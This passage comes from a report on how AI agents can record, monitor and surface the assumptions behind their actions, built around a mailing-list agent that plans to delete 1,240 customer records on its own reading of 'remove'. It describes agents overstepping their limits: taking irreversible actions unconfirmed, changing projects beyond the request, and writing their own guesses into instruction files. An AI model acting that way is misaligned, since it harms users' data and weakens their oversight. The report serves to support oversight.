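| test-hypothesis | To find out whether something it believes is true |
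| change-state | To make a lasting change that is part of the task |
| verify | To confirm that finished work is correct |
| setup | To prepare, for example by installing software |
| revert | To undo an earlier change that was wrong |
| cleanup | To delete its own temporary files |

The right type depends on what the agent is trying to find out or achieve, so the same command can have different types. Running a program's tests is "test-hypothesis" if the agent expects a particular failure and "verify" if it believes the work is done. For a hypothesis, the reason must state the belief and what result would disprove it. The tool also rejects reasons shorter than 20 characters.

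The surrounding software appends each accepted call and its result to a journal. Because the agent has declared what kind of act it is performing, the software can compare the declaration with the command, which a plain log of commands would not allow. For example, the software could refuse a call of type "collect-info" that deletes a file, and this check doesn't require understanding the task.

In one run, the agent had to count distinct customers. The program's documentation said to count them across all orders, which would have given seven. The agent misread this. In its journal, it explained a test by writing that the answer should be four, and it listed four names. The misreading was therefore on record before the final check failed, in a form that the commands alone would not have shown.

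The published demonstrations cover only a few small tasks, and every reason makes a call longer and more expensive. The software also can't detect a reason that is false but plausible. A bigger problem for recording interpretive choices is that the form has no field for alternatives. On Thursday evening, the agent could label its command "change-state" and write "Delete inactive customers so that Friday's campaign doesn't reach them." The tool would accept this reason, which is a good one but leaves out that unsubscribing the same customers would also have kept them out of the campaign.

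### What the record has to contain

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that an entry such as "selected tool A" can't be re-evaluated later, because it records the outcome but not the alternatives, the constraints or the evidence available at the time. Jarmak advises keeping references to the inputs the agent had, any rejected alternatives the system represented, and the version of the model or rule that made the choice. A reference to the "current" state of the files is no use, because the files will have changed by the time anyone looks.

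The same advice separates observations from interpretations. The database's reply that a table has a "subscribed" column is an observation, while the agent's belief that "remove" means "delete" is an interpretation. If both appear as ordinary messages in one list, later readers will tend to treat the belief as something the database confirmed. Jarmak acknowledges that the only support for recording decisions this way is anecdotal reports from two practitioners.

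*Lore*, the proposal to keep reasons in commit messages, has fields for constraints and rejected alternatives. It also has fields for how much a mistake could affect, whether the change can be reversed, and what nobody has tested, which matter for an agent with access to live data. *Lore* is also only a proposal, with no experiment to support it.

*Record Sufficiency* gives a test for which fields a record needs. A reader should be able to use the record to explain a decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The paper lists ten questions that a record must answer, and justifies each by imagining a record that answers only the other nine. If the reader can still do all four things, the question is unnecessary. Two of the questions are easy to forget: why the matter wasn't already settled, and what the decision does not establish.

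Ten answers for every choice would be a lot to read. Applying the same test to what the marketing manager needs leaves seven fields. Five are those of the assumption record described at the start. The sixth is the wording that left the matter open, without which she can't tell whether the agent chose or merely followed her instruction. The seventh is how to undo the choice, which tells her how soon she has to read the entry. For the choice between deleting and unsubscribing, the agent might write this on Thursday afternoon:

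| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Open wording | "remove inactive customers from the mailing list" |
| Choice | Delete each inactive customer's whole record |
| Alternatives | Keep the record and set "subscribed" to "no". The customer gets no campaign emails, and the purchase history survives |
| Grounds | For: the instruction says "remove". Against: the table has a "subscribed" column (log entry 6). Not checked: whether there is a recent backup, and whether the campaign software uses the "subscribed" column |
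| What depends on it | The delete command planned for 6 p.m. today, affecting 1,240 records; the customer count in the closing report |
| How to undo it | Deleting: only from a backup. Unsubscribing: change the setting back |
| Status | Unconfirmed. Chosen by the agent at 2.10 p.m. on Thursday |

The manager can answer this in one word. Writing the entry might also change what the agent does, because deletion looks hard to justify when the alternative meets the same need and is easy to reverse. It is an open question whether agents would reconsider after filling in such a form.

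Different parties should fill in different fields. The surrounding software already has the time, the model version and the log entry number, so it should record them rather than rely on the agent, which could get them wrong. The agent has to supply the choice and the alternatives it considered, since no other party can. Only a person should be able to change the status to "confirmed".

An entry's status matters to other agents too. *Coding agents love decision records*, an article on a developer's website, warns that an agent may follow a recorded decision more rigidly than a person would. If the record lists deleting inactive customers as a decision and doesn't show that the manager never agreed to it, an agent that reads it next month could treat a guess as policy.

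Software can do only a limited check that the agent has filled in the form. *Record Sufficiency* tested an existing format for decision records on 164 versions of three invented records, each version with one deliberate fault. The standard check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, including records with empty answers and records that cited evidence they didn't contain. Additional checks can catch faults like these, but they can't determine whether an answer is specific enough to use or whether it is true.

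### Choices that escape the record

If the agent recognizes only one meaning of "remove", writing a plan or a reason beside each command doesn't help. A second model that reviews the finished work may detect the other meaning, but it depends on visible clues. AssumptionMiner, for instance, tended to miss the decision to keep user accounts in memory when the only sign of it was a line creating an empty collection called "users". A second model with the same learned habits as the first may also default to the same reading.

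Some choices are defaults that nobody made deliberately. In the mailing list example, the deadline falls at midnight in the server's time zone because the server is set that way. Not making a backup is also a default. The Epistemic Agent requires a reason for every command, but skipping a backup involves no command, so the agent never has to give a reason for it. In the retail experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the choice between two customers with the same name happened inside the lookup tool, so the agent could not have recorded it. A fixed list of questions, such as whether there is a backup, can catch only the defaults that somebody has already thought of.

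In long tasks, agents make some choices across many steps rather than in any single one. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent why a prompting method improves results on some tests and not others. By the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also reduced six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Each step may have had a sensible reason, but together they change what the findings mean. If the agent recorded a reason for every command, the researcher would have hundreds of entries but no way to see which of them belong together.

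Atlas instead draws the run as a tree whose branches are the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Each branch includes the reason and links to the papers, experiments and reports that resulted. This suits choices that build up gradually, but the system has to recognise when the agent changes direction, and an agent may adopt a threshold without treating it as a change. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the surrounding software stores each decision with its goal, its constraints and references to the evidence, so that later steps can check whether the basis for the decision still holds. AssumptionMiner has been tried only on single short programs, so its results don't show whether it can capture choices that build up gradually.

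The mailing list example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent first writes a query for customers who have opened no email in twelve months and saves the result as "inactive_customers", the name every later step uses. When the agent deletes the records, the command no longer shows how "inactive" was defined, and a reason such as "delete the inactive customers" is accurate as far as the agent can tell. A record has to link the deletion back to the query to show the definition.

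Extraction from finished work finds choices that the agent didn't report, and it can be done before a deletion because the command is finished text before anyone runs it. The surrounding software could hold back the delete command, give it to a second model together with the manager's instruction and the earlier query, and ask which decisions the instruction didn't require. The customer records would still exist during this check. On the evidence from AssumptionMiner, the second model might still miss a third of the choices, and possibly more, since that benchmark contained no operations on live data.

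## How are recorded assumptions revisited and audited later?

An accurate record of an assumption can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the marketing manager tells the agent to unsubscribe the inactive customers instead of deleting them, then has an agent repeat the job before every monthly campaign. Each month, a new session starts from the assumptions recorded in the first. Six months later, more customers may use mail programs that block tracking images, the company may have bought new campaign software, and the manager may want "inactive" to mean something else.

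Meir Lehman, who began studying how software changes at IBM in the late 1960s, argued that every program that deals with the real world has this problem. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The real world has an unlimited number of properties, and they keep changing.
2. A program is finite, so it can take account of only some of them.
3. For each property that it leaves out, the program embodies at least one assumption, such as that the property doesn't matter.
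4. A change in the world can make any of these assumptions false, even if nobody touches the program.

They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a program will remain satisfactory, and that changing software consists mainly of keeping its assumptions valid. They also report that every failed system they had recently examined failed because of an assumption that was unjustified from the start or had become invalid. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they define assumptions so broadly that it is hard to think of a failure that wouldn't count.

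Lehman and Ramil accept that the argument rules out a complete list of assumptions. They recommend reviewing the known ones at regular intervals and whenever the program or its surroundings change. The interval depends on how critical the software is and how quickly its surroundings change.

### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units for safety, but both ran the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

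Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so the launch team could quickly resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

The alignment function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a limited range. Engineers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. They protected four but left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning held for the velocity variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed in the standby unit and, 0.05 seconds later, in the active one. Both units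 shut down, as their specification required. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The assumption was not a secret, since project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it. But the source code contained no reference to the reasons, and the project had so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find them. The Board's findings make it possible to compare the records and checks that might have exposed the error:

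| Record or check | What happened | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons beside the code | The programmers gave none | Possibly, if a reviewer had compared them with the new trajectory |
| A statement of the unit's operating limits | The specification didn't include one | Yes, by revealing the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's specification | The partners agreed to leave it out | Probably, because it would have called for a test |
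| A ground test with simulated flight signals | Nobody ran one | Yes |
| A full flight simulation that included the real unit | The team used a software substitute | Probably |
| An error check during the flight | The software detected the error and shut the unit down | Yes, but the response destroyed the rocket |

The statement of limits would probably have taken the least effort of these. Anyone reusing the unit could have read which conditions it depended on and compared them with the new rocket. The Board wanted such statements to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It had the advantage of hindsight, and it acknowledged that reviewers on a project of this size successfully deal with thousands of potential problems.

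An agent that reuses last month's query is in much the same position as the engineers who reused the Ariane 4 software, so its record should include the conditions under which the query worked, such as the version of the campaign software and how the company records opened emails.

### Setting warning signs in advance

Knowing the conditions helps only if someone notices when they change. Assumption-Based Planning is a method for arranging this, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army's plans for up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

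1. **Find the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were it false. Dewar later called such assumptions "load-bearing".
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false during the period that the plan covers.
3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
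4. **Define shaping actions**, which try to keep the assumption true (or make it fail, if that would be better).
5. **Define hedging actions**, which prepare for its failure.

One example of signposts comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold up, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union's share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit might not last if the Soviet Union reformed and relations improved. They identified people who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985, Shell had a warning sign long before one could appear in gas prices.

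Many signposts are less clear. The Army's planners considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper, but they couldn't find any single event that would show that this had happened. Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost, because it may be someone outside their own organisation. This matters for an agent that runs once a month, since it can't notice anything between runs. For the mailing list, the plan might look like this:

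| Load-bearing assumption | What could make it false | Signpost | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded opens show who reads the emails | More mail programs block tracking images | The share of inactive customers rises sharply in one month | The agent, at the start of each run |
| The campaign software respects the "subscribed" setting | The company replaces the software | An unsubscribed test address receives a campaign | A scheduled program, after each campaign |
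| The manager still wants to exclude inactive customers | She decides to win some of them back | She plans an offer for former customers | The manager |

As a shaping action, the manager could ask the IT department to tell her before it replaces the campaign software. As a hedging action, the agent could save a list of the customers it unsubscribes each month, so it can restore them if one of the assumptions fails.

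The evidence for the method is mainly its users' experience. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they count theirs a success because planners found it useful. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, reports that the method typically uncovers one or two important assumptions that planners hadn't stated. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. Finding this assumption made the downturn less surprising, but the market turned before the company had fully considered that possibility, so it was only partly prepared.

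Dewar also observes that assumptions an organisation once stated openly can become part of its standard procedures, where people forget them or stop questioning them. The same can happen to the assumptions in an agent's saved query, and after six successful runs nobody has an obvious reason to check them.

### Monitoring assumptions while the software runs

Software can monitor some signposts continuously. Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather pioneered this approach, called requirements monitoring, in the 1990s. A monitor compares a system's behavior with its requirements, and a deviation may mean an assumption about the system's surroundings has failed.

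In *Requirements-Aware Systems*, Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues propose keeping the goals, requirements and domain assumptions in the running system's memory, together with the links between them. If an assumption turns out to be false, the software can follow the links to find which goals are at risk. Maintainers could also query the system to find which assumptions a goal relies on, and Sawyer and colleagues suggest this may be more valuable than letting the software adapt itself. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

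In *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty*, Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo call assumptions that designers can't verify with confidence "claims". The running system monitors each claim. If a claim proves false, the system works out the effect on its goals and automatically selects another way to achieve them.

Many assumptions fail only some of the time, so a monitor also needs a way to decide how much failure is too much. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, define a goal's satisfaction rate by looking at every state the system can be in:

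satisfaction rate = the minimum, over all states *s*, of (possible behaviours from *s* that achieve the goal ÷ all possible behaviours from *s*)

A goal's rate is the lowest share of possible behaviours that achieve it from any state, so if the shares from three states are 10%, 20% and 30%, the rate is 10%. An obstacle's rate is the highest share of behaviours in which it occurs. The monitor estimates the obstacles' rates from what it observes and uses them to calculate the goals' rates. If a goal's rate falls below the required level, the system switches to a better countermeasure that engineers prepared in advance. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde carried out only a preliminary evaluation, on parts of an ambulance dispatch system.

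In the mailing list example, one obstacle is that a customer can read the emails and still have no recorded opens. Suppose the query selects 1,240 customers, and 62 of them clicked on a link in a campaign email during the past year. The query is then wrong about at least 5% of the customers it selected. If the manager has set a limit of 2%, the agent should stop or switch to a rule she has already approved, such as counting clicks as well as opens.

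These monitors can also return "inconclusive" when the events so far don't settle whether a condition holds. An agent should likewise record when the evidence for or against an assumption is inconclusive. For example, three campaigns without a complaint don't confirm an assumption that none of them tested.

Monitoring works less well for interpretive choices, because a monitor, like an assertion, can test only what the program can observe. The best available signs of a wrong interpretation are indirect, such as the manager restoring customers whom the agent has unsubscribed. Much also depends on how the system responds to an error. Ariane 5's software detected the error, but its response made the situation worse. Unlike a rocket in flight, a monthly mailing-list clean-up can wait, so the safe response is usually to pause and ask.

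### Replacing old records without deleting them

When a monitor or a person finds that an assumption has failed, someone has to update the record. Architecture decision records keep the old entry and mark it as superseded, which is also useful for agents that work across sessions. If the manager replaces twelve months with six and the old entry disappears, a later agent may suggest twelve months again because it doesn't know she rejected it. If the old entry stays but isn't marked as superseded, the agent may follow it.

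The person who updates the entry also has to find everything that relied on it. The assumption database that Lewis and colleagues built was meant to help with this by letting a team search for assumptions that a proposed change would break. For example, the programmers had recorded in their own code that the program relied on Oracle 9i, a particular machine, a particular driver and a database with a particular name. Anyone planning to replace Oracle could find those entries before starting work.

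*Lore*, the proposal to keep reasons in commit messages, offers a similar search designed for agents. Before an agent changes a file, it runs a command that lists the recorded decisions behind that file. Lines marked "Rejected" list approaches that an earlier agent ruled out, and lines marked "Directive" contain instructions for whoever changes the code next. In the paper's example, a program refreshes a user's login after a broad range of errors, because the login service returns inconsistent error codes. The directive is not to narrow that range without checking how the service behaves.

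The same message records the constraint that the login service doesn't support a certain way of checking logins. If the service's team adds support next year, the constraint will be false but the message will still state it. *Lore* includes a command that lists constraints that may be out of date. Age alone would be a poor way to pick them, because some constraints last for decades and others fail within a week. A constraint would be easier to check if the agent recorded a signpost with it, such as a new version of the login service.

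Instruction files carry a greater risk. Many coding agents read a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. People use it for commands, conventions and facts about the project, but agents can often edit it too. An agent might add "Customers with no opens in twelve months are inactive" after its first run, and a later agent could mistake this for the manager's instruction, just as it could with an unmarked decision record. A stale line can also do more damage here than in a decision record, because the agent reads it every session, whether or not it is relevant. Each line that began as an assumption therefore needs a date and a status, like any entry in an assumption record.

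### When a guess becomes an established fact

An agent that takes over from another may know only that an entry is "confirmed", and it can easily assume the confirmation covers more than it does. *Record Sufficiency* examines this problem for institutions. In one of its invented cases, a company approves an image for one web page, in three countries, for six months. A later reader who sees only the word "released" may think the company can use the image anywhere.

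The ten questions in *Record Sufficiency* are meant to prevent such misreadings. The table gives the answers for the first mailing list clean-up, assuming the manager approved the definition of "inactive".

| Question | Answer for the mailing list |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The agent proposed that "inactive" means no email opened in twelve months |
| Why wasn't this already settled? | The instruction didn't define the word, and purchases were another possible measure |
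| What material did the decision rest on? | The instruction and the columns of the customer table |
| Who decided? | The marketing manager |
| Which rule applied, and how? | No written rule; she used her own judgement |
| What status resulted, where does it apply and for how long? | Confirmed, for Friday's campaign only |
| What does the status not establish? | That these customers no longer buy anything, or that an agent may delete their records |
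| What must remain true? | The company still records opens reliably |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The query, yes, on a copy of the old table; the manager's judgement, no |
| On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where? | If an active customer is on the list, by writing to the manager |

The answer about what must remain true lets a later agent recognise that a confirmation has lapsed, even if nobody has withdrawn it. The answer about where the status applies is equally important, because the manager approved the definition for one campaign. An agent that uses it every month is making a new assumption that her approval still applies.

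### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor who wasn't involved has to judge whether the decision was right and whether the record of it is true. *Record Sufficiency* distinguishes these two questions with two invented records that pass all its automatic checks.

In one example, a system flags a change to a clinical trial as important under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial began enrolling patients. The recorded dates show that the change was made before enrollment began, so the decision is wrong. Because the record is accurate, an auditor can apply the rule again and find the mistake.

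The other record concerns a disputed label in a dataset. Two annotators had voted for the label and one against, but the record describes the decision as unanimous. An auditor who has only this record can't discover the lie, because a true record of a unanimous vote would look the same. The auditor would have to compare the record with the annotation software's log, which the decision-maker didn't write.

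*Record Sufficiency* cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

To audit the mailing list, an outsider would therefore need:

- the manager's original instruction and her reply, from the company's messaging system
- the action log and the database's own log, with times that the agent can't alter
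- the query and, if the company may lawfully keep it, a copy of the customer table as it was
- the version of the model and the instruction files that the agent read
- every version of the assumption record, including the superseded ones

Some of this evidence disappears unless someone arranges to keep it. The Ariane 5 investigators learned much from the memory of the unit that failed last, but only because searchers recovered it from mangrove swamp and savanna. The rocket could transmit that information only from whichever unit failed first. The Inquiry Board recommended sending more data to the ground after a failure, so investigators would depend less on finding the wreckage.

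### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this evidence for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. An agent that cleans up a mailing list would almost certainly fall outside that class.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too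 much.

These articles cover events, but they don't explicitly require a record of interpretive choices. Suppose an employer asks an agent to shortlist applicants with "relevant experience", and the agent counts only years spent in the same job title. A log of each application, score and result could meet Article 12 without mentioning that definition. Article 14 requires that people can interpret the scores correctly, which arguably means they must know the definition, but it doesn't prescribe a record.

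Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document their main design choices, including their reasons and assumptions. That covers what the developers assumed when they built the system, but not what an agent later assumes about an employer's instruction. *Record Sufficiency* notes that Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agent's definition of "relevant experience" could well be one of those elements.

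The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most of the high-risk rules would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Anyone planning for the rules should therefore check the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act and the list of standards that the Commission has formally recognised.

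Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires online platforms to give reasons each time they remove or restrict content, and the platforms submit these statements to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* examined 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to grade them and a person to check the grades. The database has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, yet 18 of the statements contained no such explanation in any text field. One platform had filled a required field with "VIDE", French for "empty", which an automatic check for empty fields would accept. The sample is small, and almost all of it comes from one day.

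## Which choices should be put in front of a person?

A complete record is useful to an auditor, but the marketing manager has other work to do. If the agent shows her every choice, she may miss the one about deleting customer records. The agent can treat a choice in four ways, which the table lists from most to least demanding of her attention.

| Treatment | What the person does | When it suits | Mailing-list example |
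|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting | Answers before the agent continues | A mistake would be serious and hard to undo | Deleting the records or only unsubscribing the customers |
| Show for review | Reads a short list and objects if necessary | A mistake matters, but someone can still correct it | Counting twelve months without an opened email as inactive |
| Keep in a searchable log | Nothing, unless a problem comes up | The choice rarely matters but might explain a later fault | Updating the records in batches of 100 |
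| Leave unrecorded | Nothing | No reasonable person would care | The order of the rows in a temporary file |

Storage is cheap and nobody has to read the log, so the agent can record choices there freely. The difficult decisions are about the first two rows.

Whether a person should settle a choice in advance or review it later can depend on another choice. If the agent only unsubscribes customers, the manager can correct a wrong cutoff on Monday, so it's enough to show her the cutoff for review. If the agent deletes customers' records, a wrong cutoff destroys records, so she has to decide both the cutoff and whether to delete before Thursday evening. Sometimes the agent can avoid asking a question by choosing the action that is easier to undo.

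### Why a longer list can save less

A simple model, with invented numbers throughout, illustrates how the length of the list matters. An item's expected loss is the chance that the person would choose differently, multiplied by the time it would take to repair the damage if the agent's choice stands.

| Choice | Chance she would choose otherwise | Loss if it stands | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
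| Delete instead of unsubscribe | 0.1 | 2,400 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Twelve-month cutoff | 0.3 | 120 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Server's time zone | 0.2 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

The manager is most likely to disagree about the cutoff, but deleting the records accounts for most of the expected loss because rebuilding them would take 40 hours.

Showing her an item only helps if she notices the problem, and the chance of that falls as the list grows. If *c*(*n*) is the chance that she catches a wrong choice on a list of *n* items, then

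expected saving = *c*(*n*) × (sum of the expected losses on the list)

Suppose she catches 90% of wrong choices on a list of three. The list then saves 0.9 × 286, or about 257 minutes. Now the agent adds nine minor items, each with an expected loss of one minute, and her catch rate drops to 60%. The longer list saves 0.6 × 295, or 177 minutes, which is 80 minutes less than the short one. To save as much time as with the short list, she would have to catch 87% of wrong choices on the longer one.

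A list can also be too short. Showing her only the deletion would save at most 240 minutes, even if she never missed it.

The model leaves out the time she spends reading and gives every item the same chance of being caught, although the agent could put the deletion at the top. It also assumes she reads the list in time.

A bigger difficulty is that the agent would have to estimate how likely the manager is to disagree, and the benchmarks of clarifying questions suggest that agents often don't notice when a request has a second reading. The loss is easier to estimate, because ordinary software can count the records a command would delete, such as 1,240. A practical ranking might therefore rely mainly on how much damage a choice could do and whether anyone could undo it.

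### What overload does to attention

The drop from 90% to 60% is an assumption, but evidence from medicine suggests that attention does fall. Many hospitals use software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of such systems and found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of the alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct.

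*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. Visits with many reminders probably differ in other ways, so the reminders may not have caused the whole drop.

Industrial plants have had the same problem. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the two operators faced 275 alarms. Later guidance for the process industries, such as the standard ISA-18.2, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. These engineering targets don't carry over to an agent's list of choices, but the standard also offers a more useful test by defining an alarm as a signal of an abnormal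 condition that requires a timely response. By the same rule, a choice that requires no response from the manager belongs in the log.

The closest evidence comes from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks whether it may run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

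In the same survey, though, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. This is some support for a short list of serious items. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and most people probably overestimate how careful they are.

The interviewees wanted more information but struggled to use what they had. Among the survey respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, while 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much of it to read. A searchable log would suit both groups because people could consult it when they needed it and ignore it until then.

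Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may just be tired. An approval is therefore weak evidence that the person agrees with a choice.

Permission prompts are also limited for interpretive choices because the user is approving an action, not the interpretation behind it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well, which its permissions allowed. In the mailing list example, a prompt might read "Delete 1,240 records?", and a manager who has just asked for inactive customers to be removed would see no reason to refuse. She needs to see the alternatives and grounds from the assumption record beside the prompt.

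### Finding out whether readers disagree

One way to keep harmless items off the list is to test whether people read the instruction differently. Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements*, call an ambiguity "nocuous", or harmful, if readers interpret it differently, and "innocuous" if they all interpret it the same way even though the wording permits another reading. To tell the two apart, they collected several people's interpretations of each phrase and checked whether a large enough share of people agreed on one. The required share can be higher for work in which a misunderstanding would do more harm.

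Suppose ten of the manager's colleagues read her instruction, and the threshold for agreement is 80%. If all ten take "Friday" to mean this coming Friday, the agent needn't ask which week she meant. But if six define "inactive" by opened emails and four by purchases, only 60% agree, so the word's ambiguity is harmful and it belongs on the list.

This test estimates the chance that the person would choose otherwise, but not the loss if the agent's choice is wrong. If nine of the ten readers take "remove" to mean "delete", the test classes the word as harmless, even though that choice has by far the largest expected loss in the model. The test also depends on the readers resembling the person who gave the instruction. An agent could ask several language models for their interpretations instead, but they may all share the same misreading.

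### A fixed limit on questions

Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub, limits the number of questions a coding agent asks the developer. The developer describes a feature in ordinary language, and the agent turns the description into a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and finally code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes checkpoints between these stages, where the developer looks for gaps in what the agent has written.

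The template for the first stage tells the agent to fill most gaps with informed guesses and to list them in a section of the specification headed "Assumptions". The agent should mark a gap as needing clarification only when the choice

- significantly affects the feature's scope or the user's experience,
- has several reasonable interpretations with different implications, and
- has no reasonable default.

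Spec Kit's template lets an agent mark no more than three gaps as questions for a person. If the agent finds more, it keeps the three most critical and guesses the rest. It ranks scope first, then security and privacy, user experience, and technical details. A later copy of the template, SkillsMP's *speckit-specify*, keeps this limit, although teams can replace the templates with their own. The agent asks about the marked gaps before acting and shows its guesses for review.

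A second command looks for remaining gaps. According to the documentation on Mintlify, it rates each part of the specification as clear, partial or missing, then asks up to five questions, one at a time. (Aporia, a system discussed later, asks up to five at a time.) The command ranks candidate questions by impact multiplied by uncertainty, which is the same calculation as expected loss, with rough judgements in place of minutes and probabilities. It leaves details such as variable names and log format to the planning stage.

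Developers can skip this command. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* leaves it out of the shorter path for small features, and GitHub's *Reference* recommends adding it where there is meaningful ambiguity. Somebody therefore has to notice ambiguity in a description before running the command that looks for it.

The two commands also differ on an important subject, data retention. The first lists it among the things not to ask about, because the agent can follow usual industry practice, while the second lists data retention policies among the decisions worth asking about. Whether to keep inactive customers' records is a data retention question, so a developer who took the shorter path might find the answer only in a line of the "Assumptions" section.

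The limit of three is easy to apply and reduces demands on the developer's attention, but it is the same for every task. If a feature has six consequential gaps, the agent asks about three and guesses the rest. The second command also recommends an answer to each question, which the developer can accept by typing "yes". The documentation advises accepting it unless there is a specific reason not to. This makes answering quick, but it encourages the fly-by approval described earlier.

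### Settling the limits in advance

Before giving an agent any work, a team can also decide what it may do alone. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a written delegation policy that sorts actions into three tiers. The table gives some of the paper's examples for a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, and also applies the tiers to the mailing list.

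| Tier | Hospital discharge system | Mailing-list agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the agent may act without review | Read the patient's chart; compare medication lists | Query the customer table; count inactive customers |
| Advisory: the agent may propose, and a person must approve | Draft discharge instructions | Unsubscribe customers |
| Prohibited: the agent may never do it | Sign discharge orders; change standing medication orders | Delete customer records |

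The policy also states when the agent must stop or hand control back. For example, the hospital system must stop if missing chart data remain unresolved after two hours, and it must pass conflicts between its parts to a clinician after a set number of attempts. Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is itself a decision about requirements, and that teams often make it by accident.

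A prohibition enforced by the surrounding software works even if the agent sees only one meaning of "remove", which is an advantage over asking the agent to judge its own uncertainty. But the tiers classify actions, and some harmless actions involve interpretive choices. The agent chooses the twelve-month cutoff when it writes a query, and reading the table falls in the autonomous tier. The policy's rules on when the agent must ask questions could cover this, for example by requiring it to confirm the definition of any group of customers before changing their records.

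Arora and colleagues also want teams to justify using an agent at all, and they rule one out where a fixed workflow is already adequate. Once the manager has defined "inactive" and chosen unsubscribing, a scheduled query could do the monthly clean-up because nothing is left to interpret.

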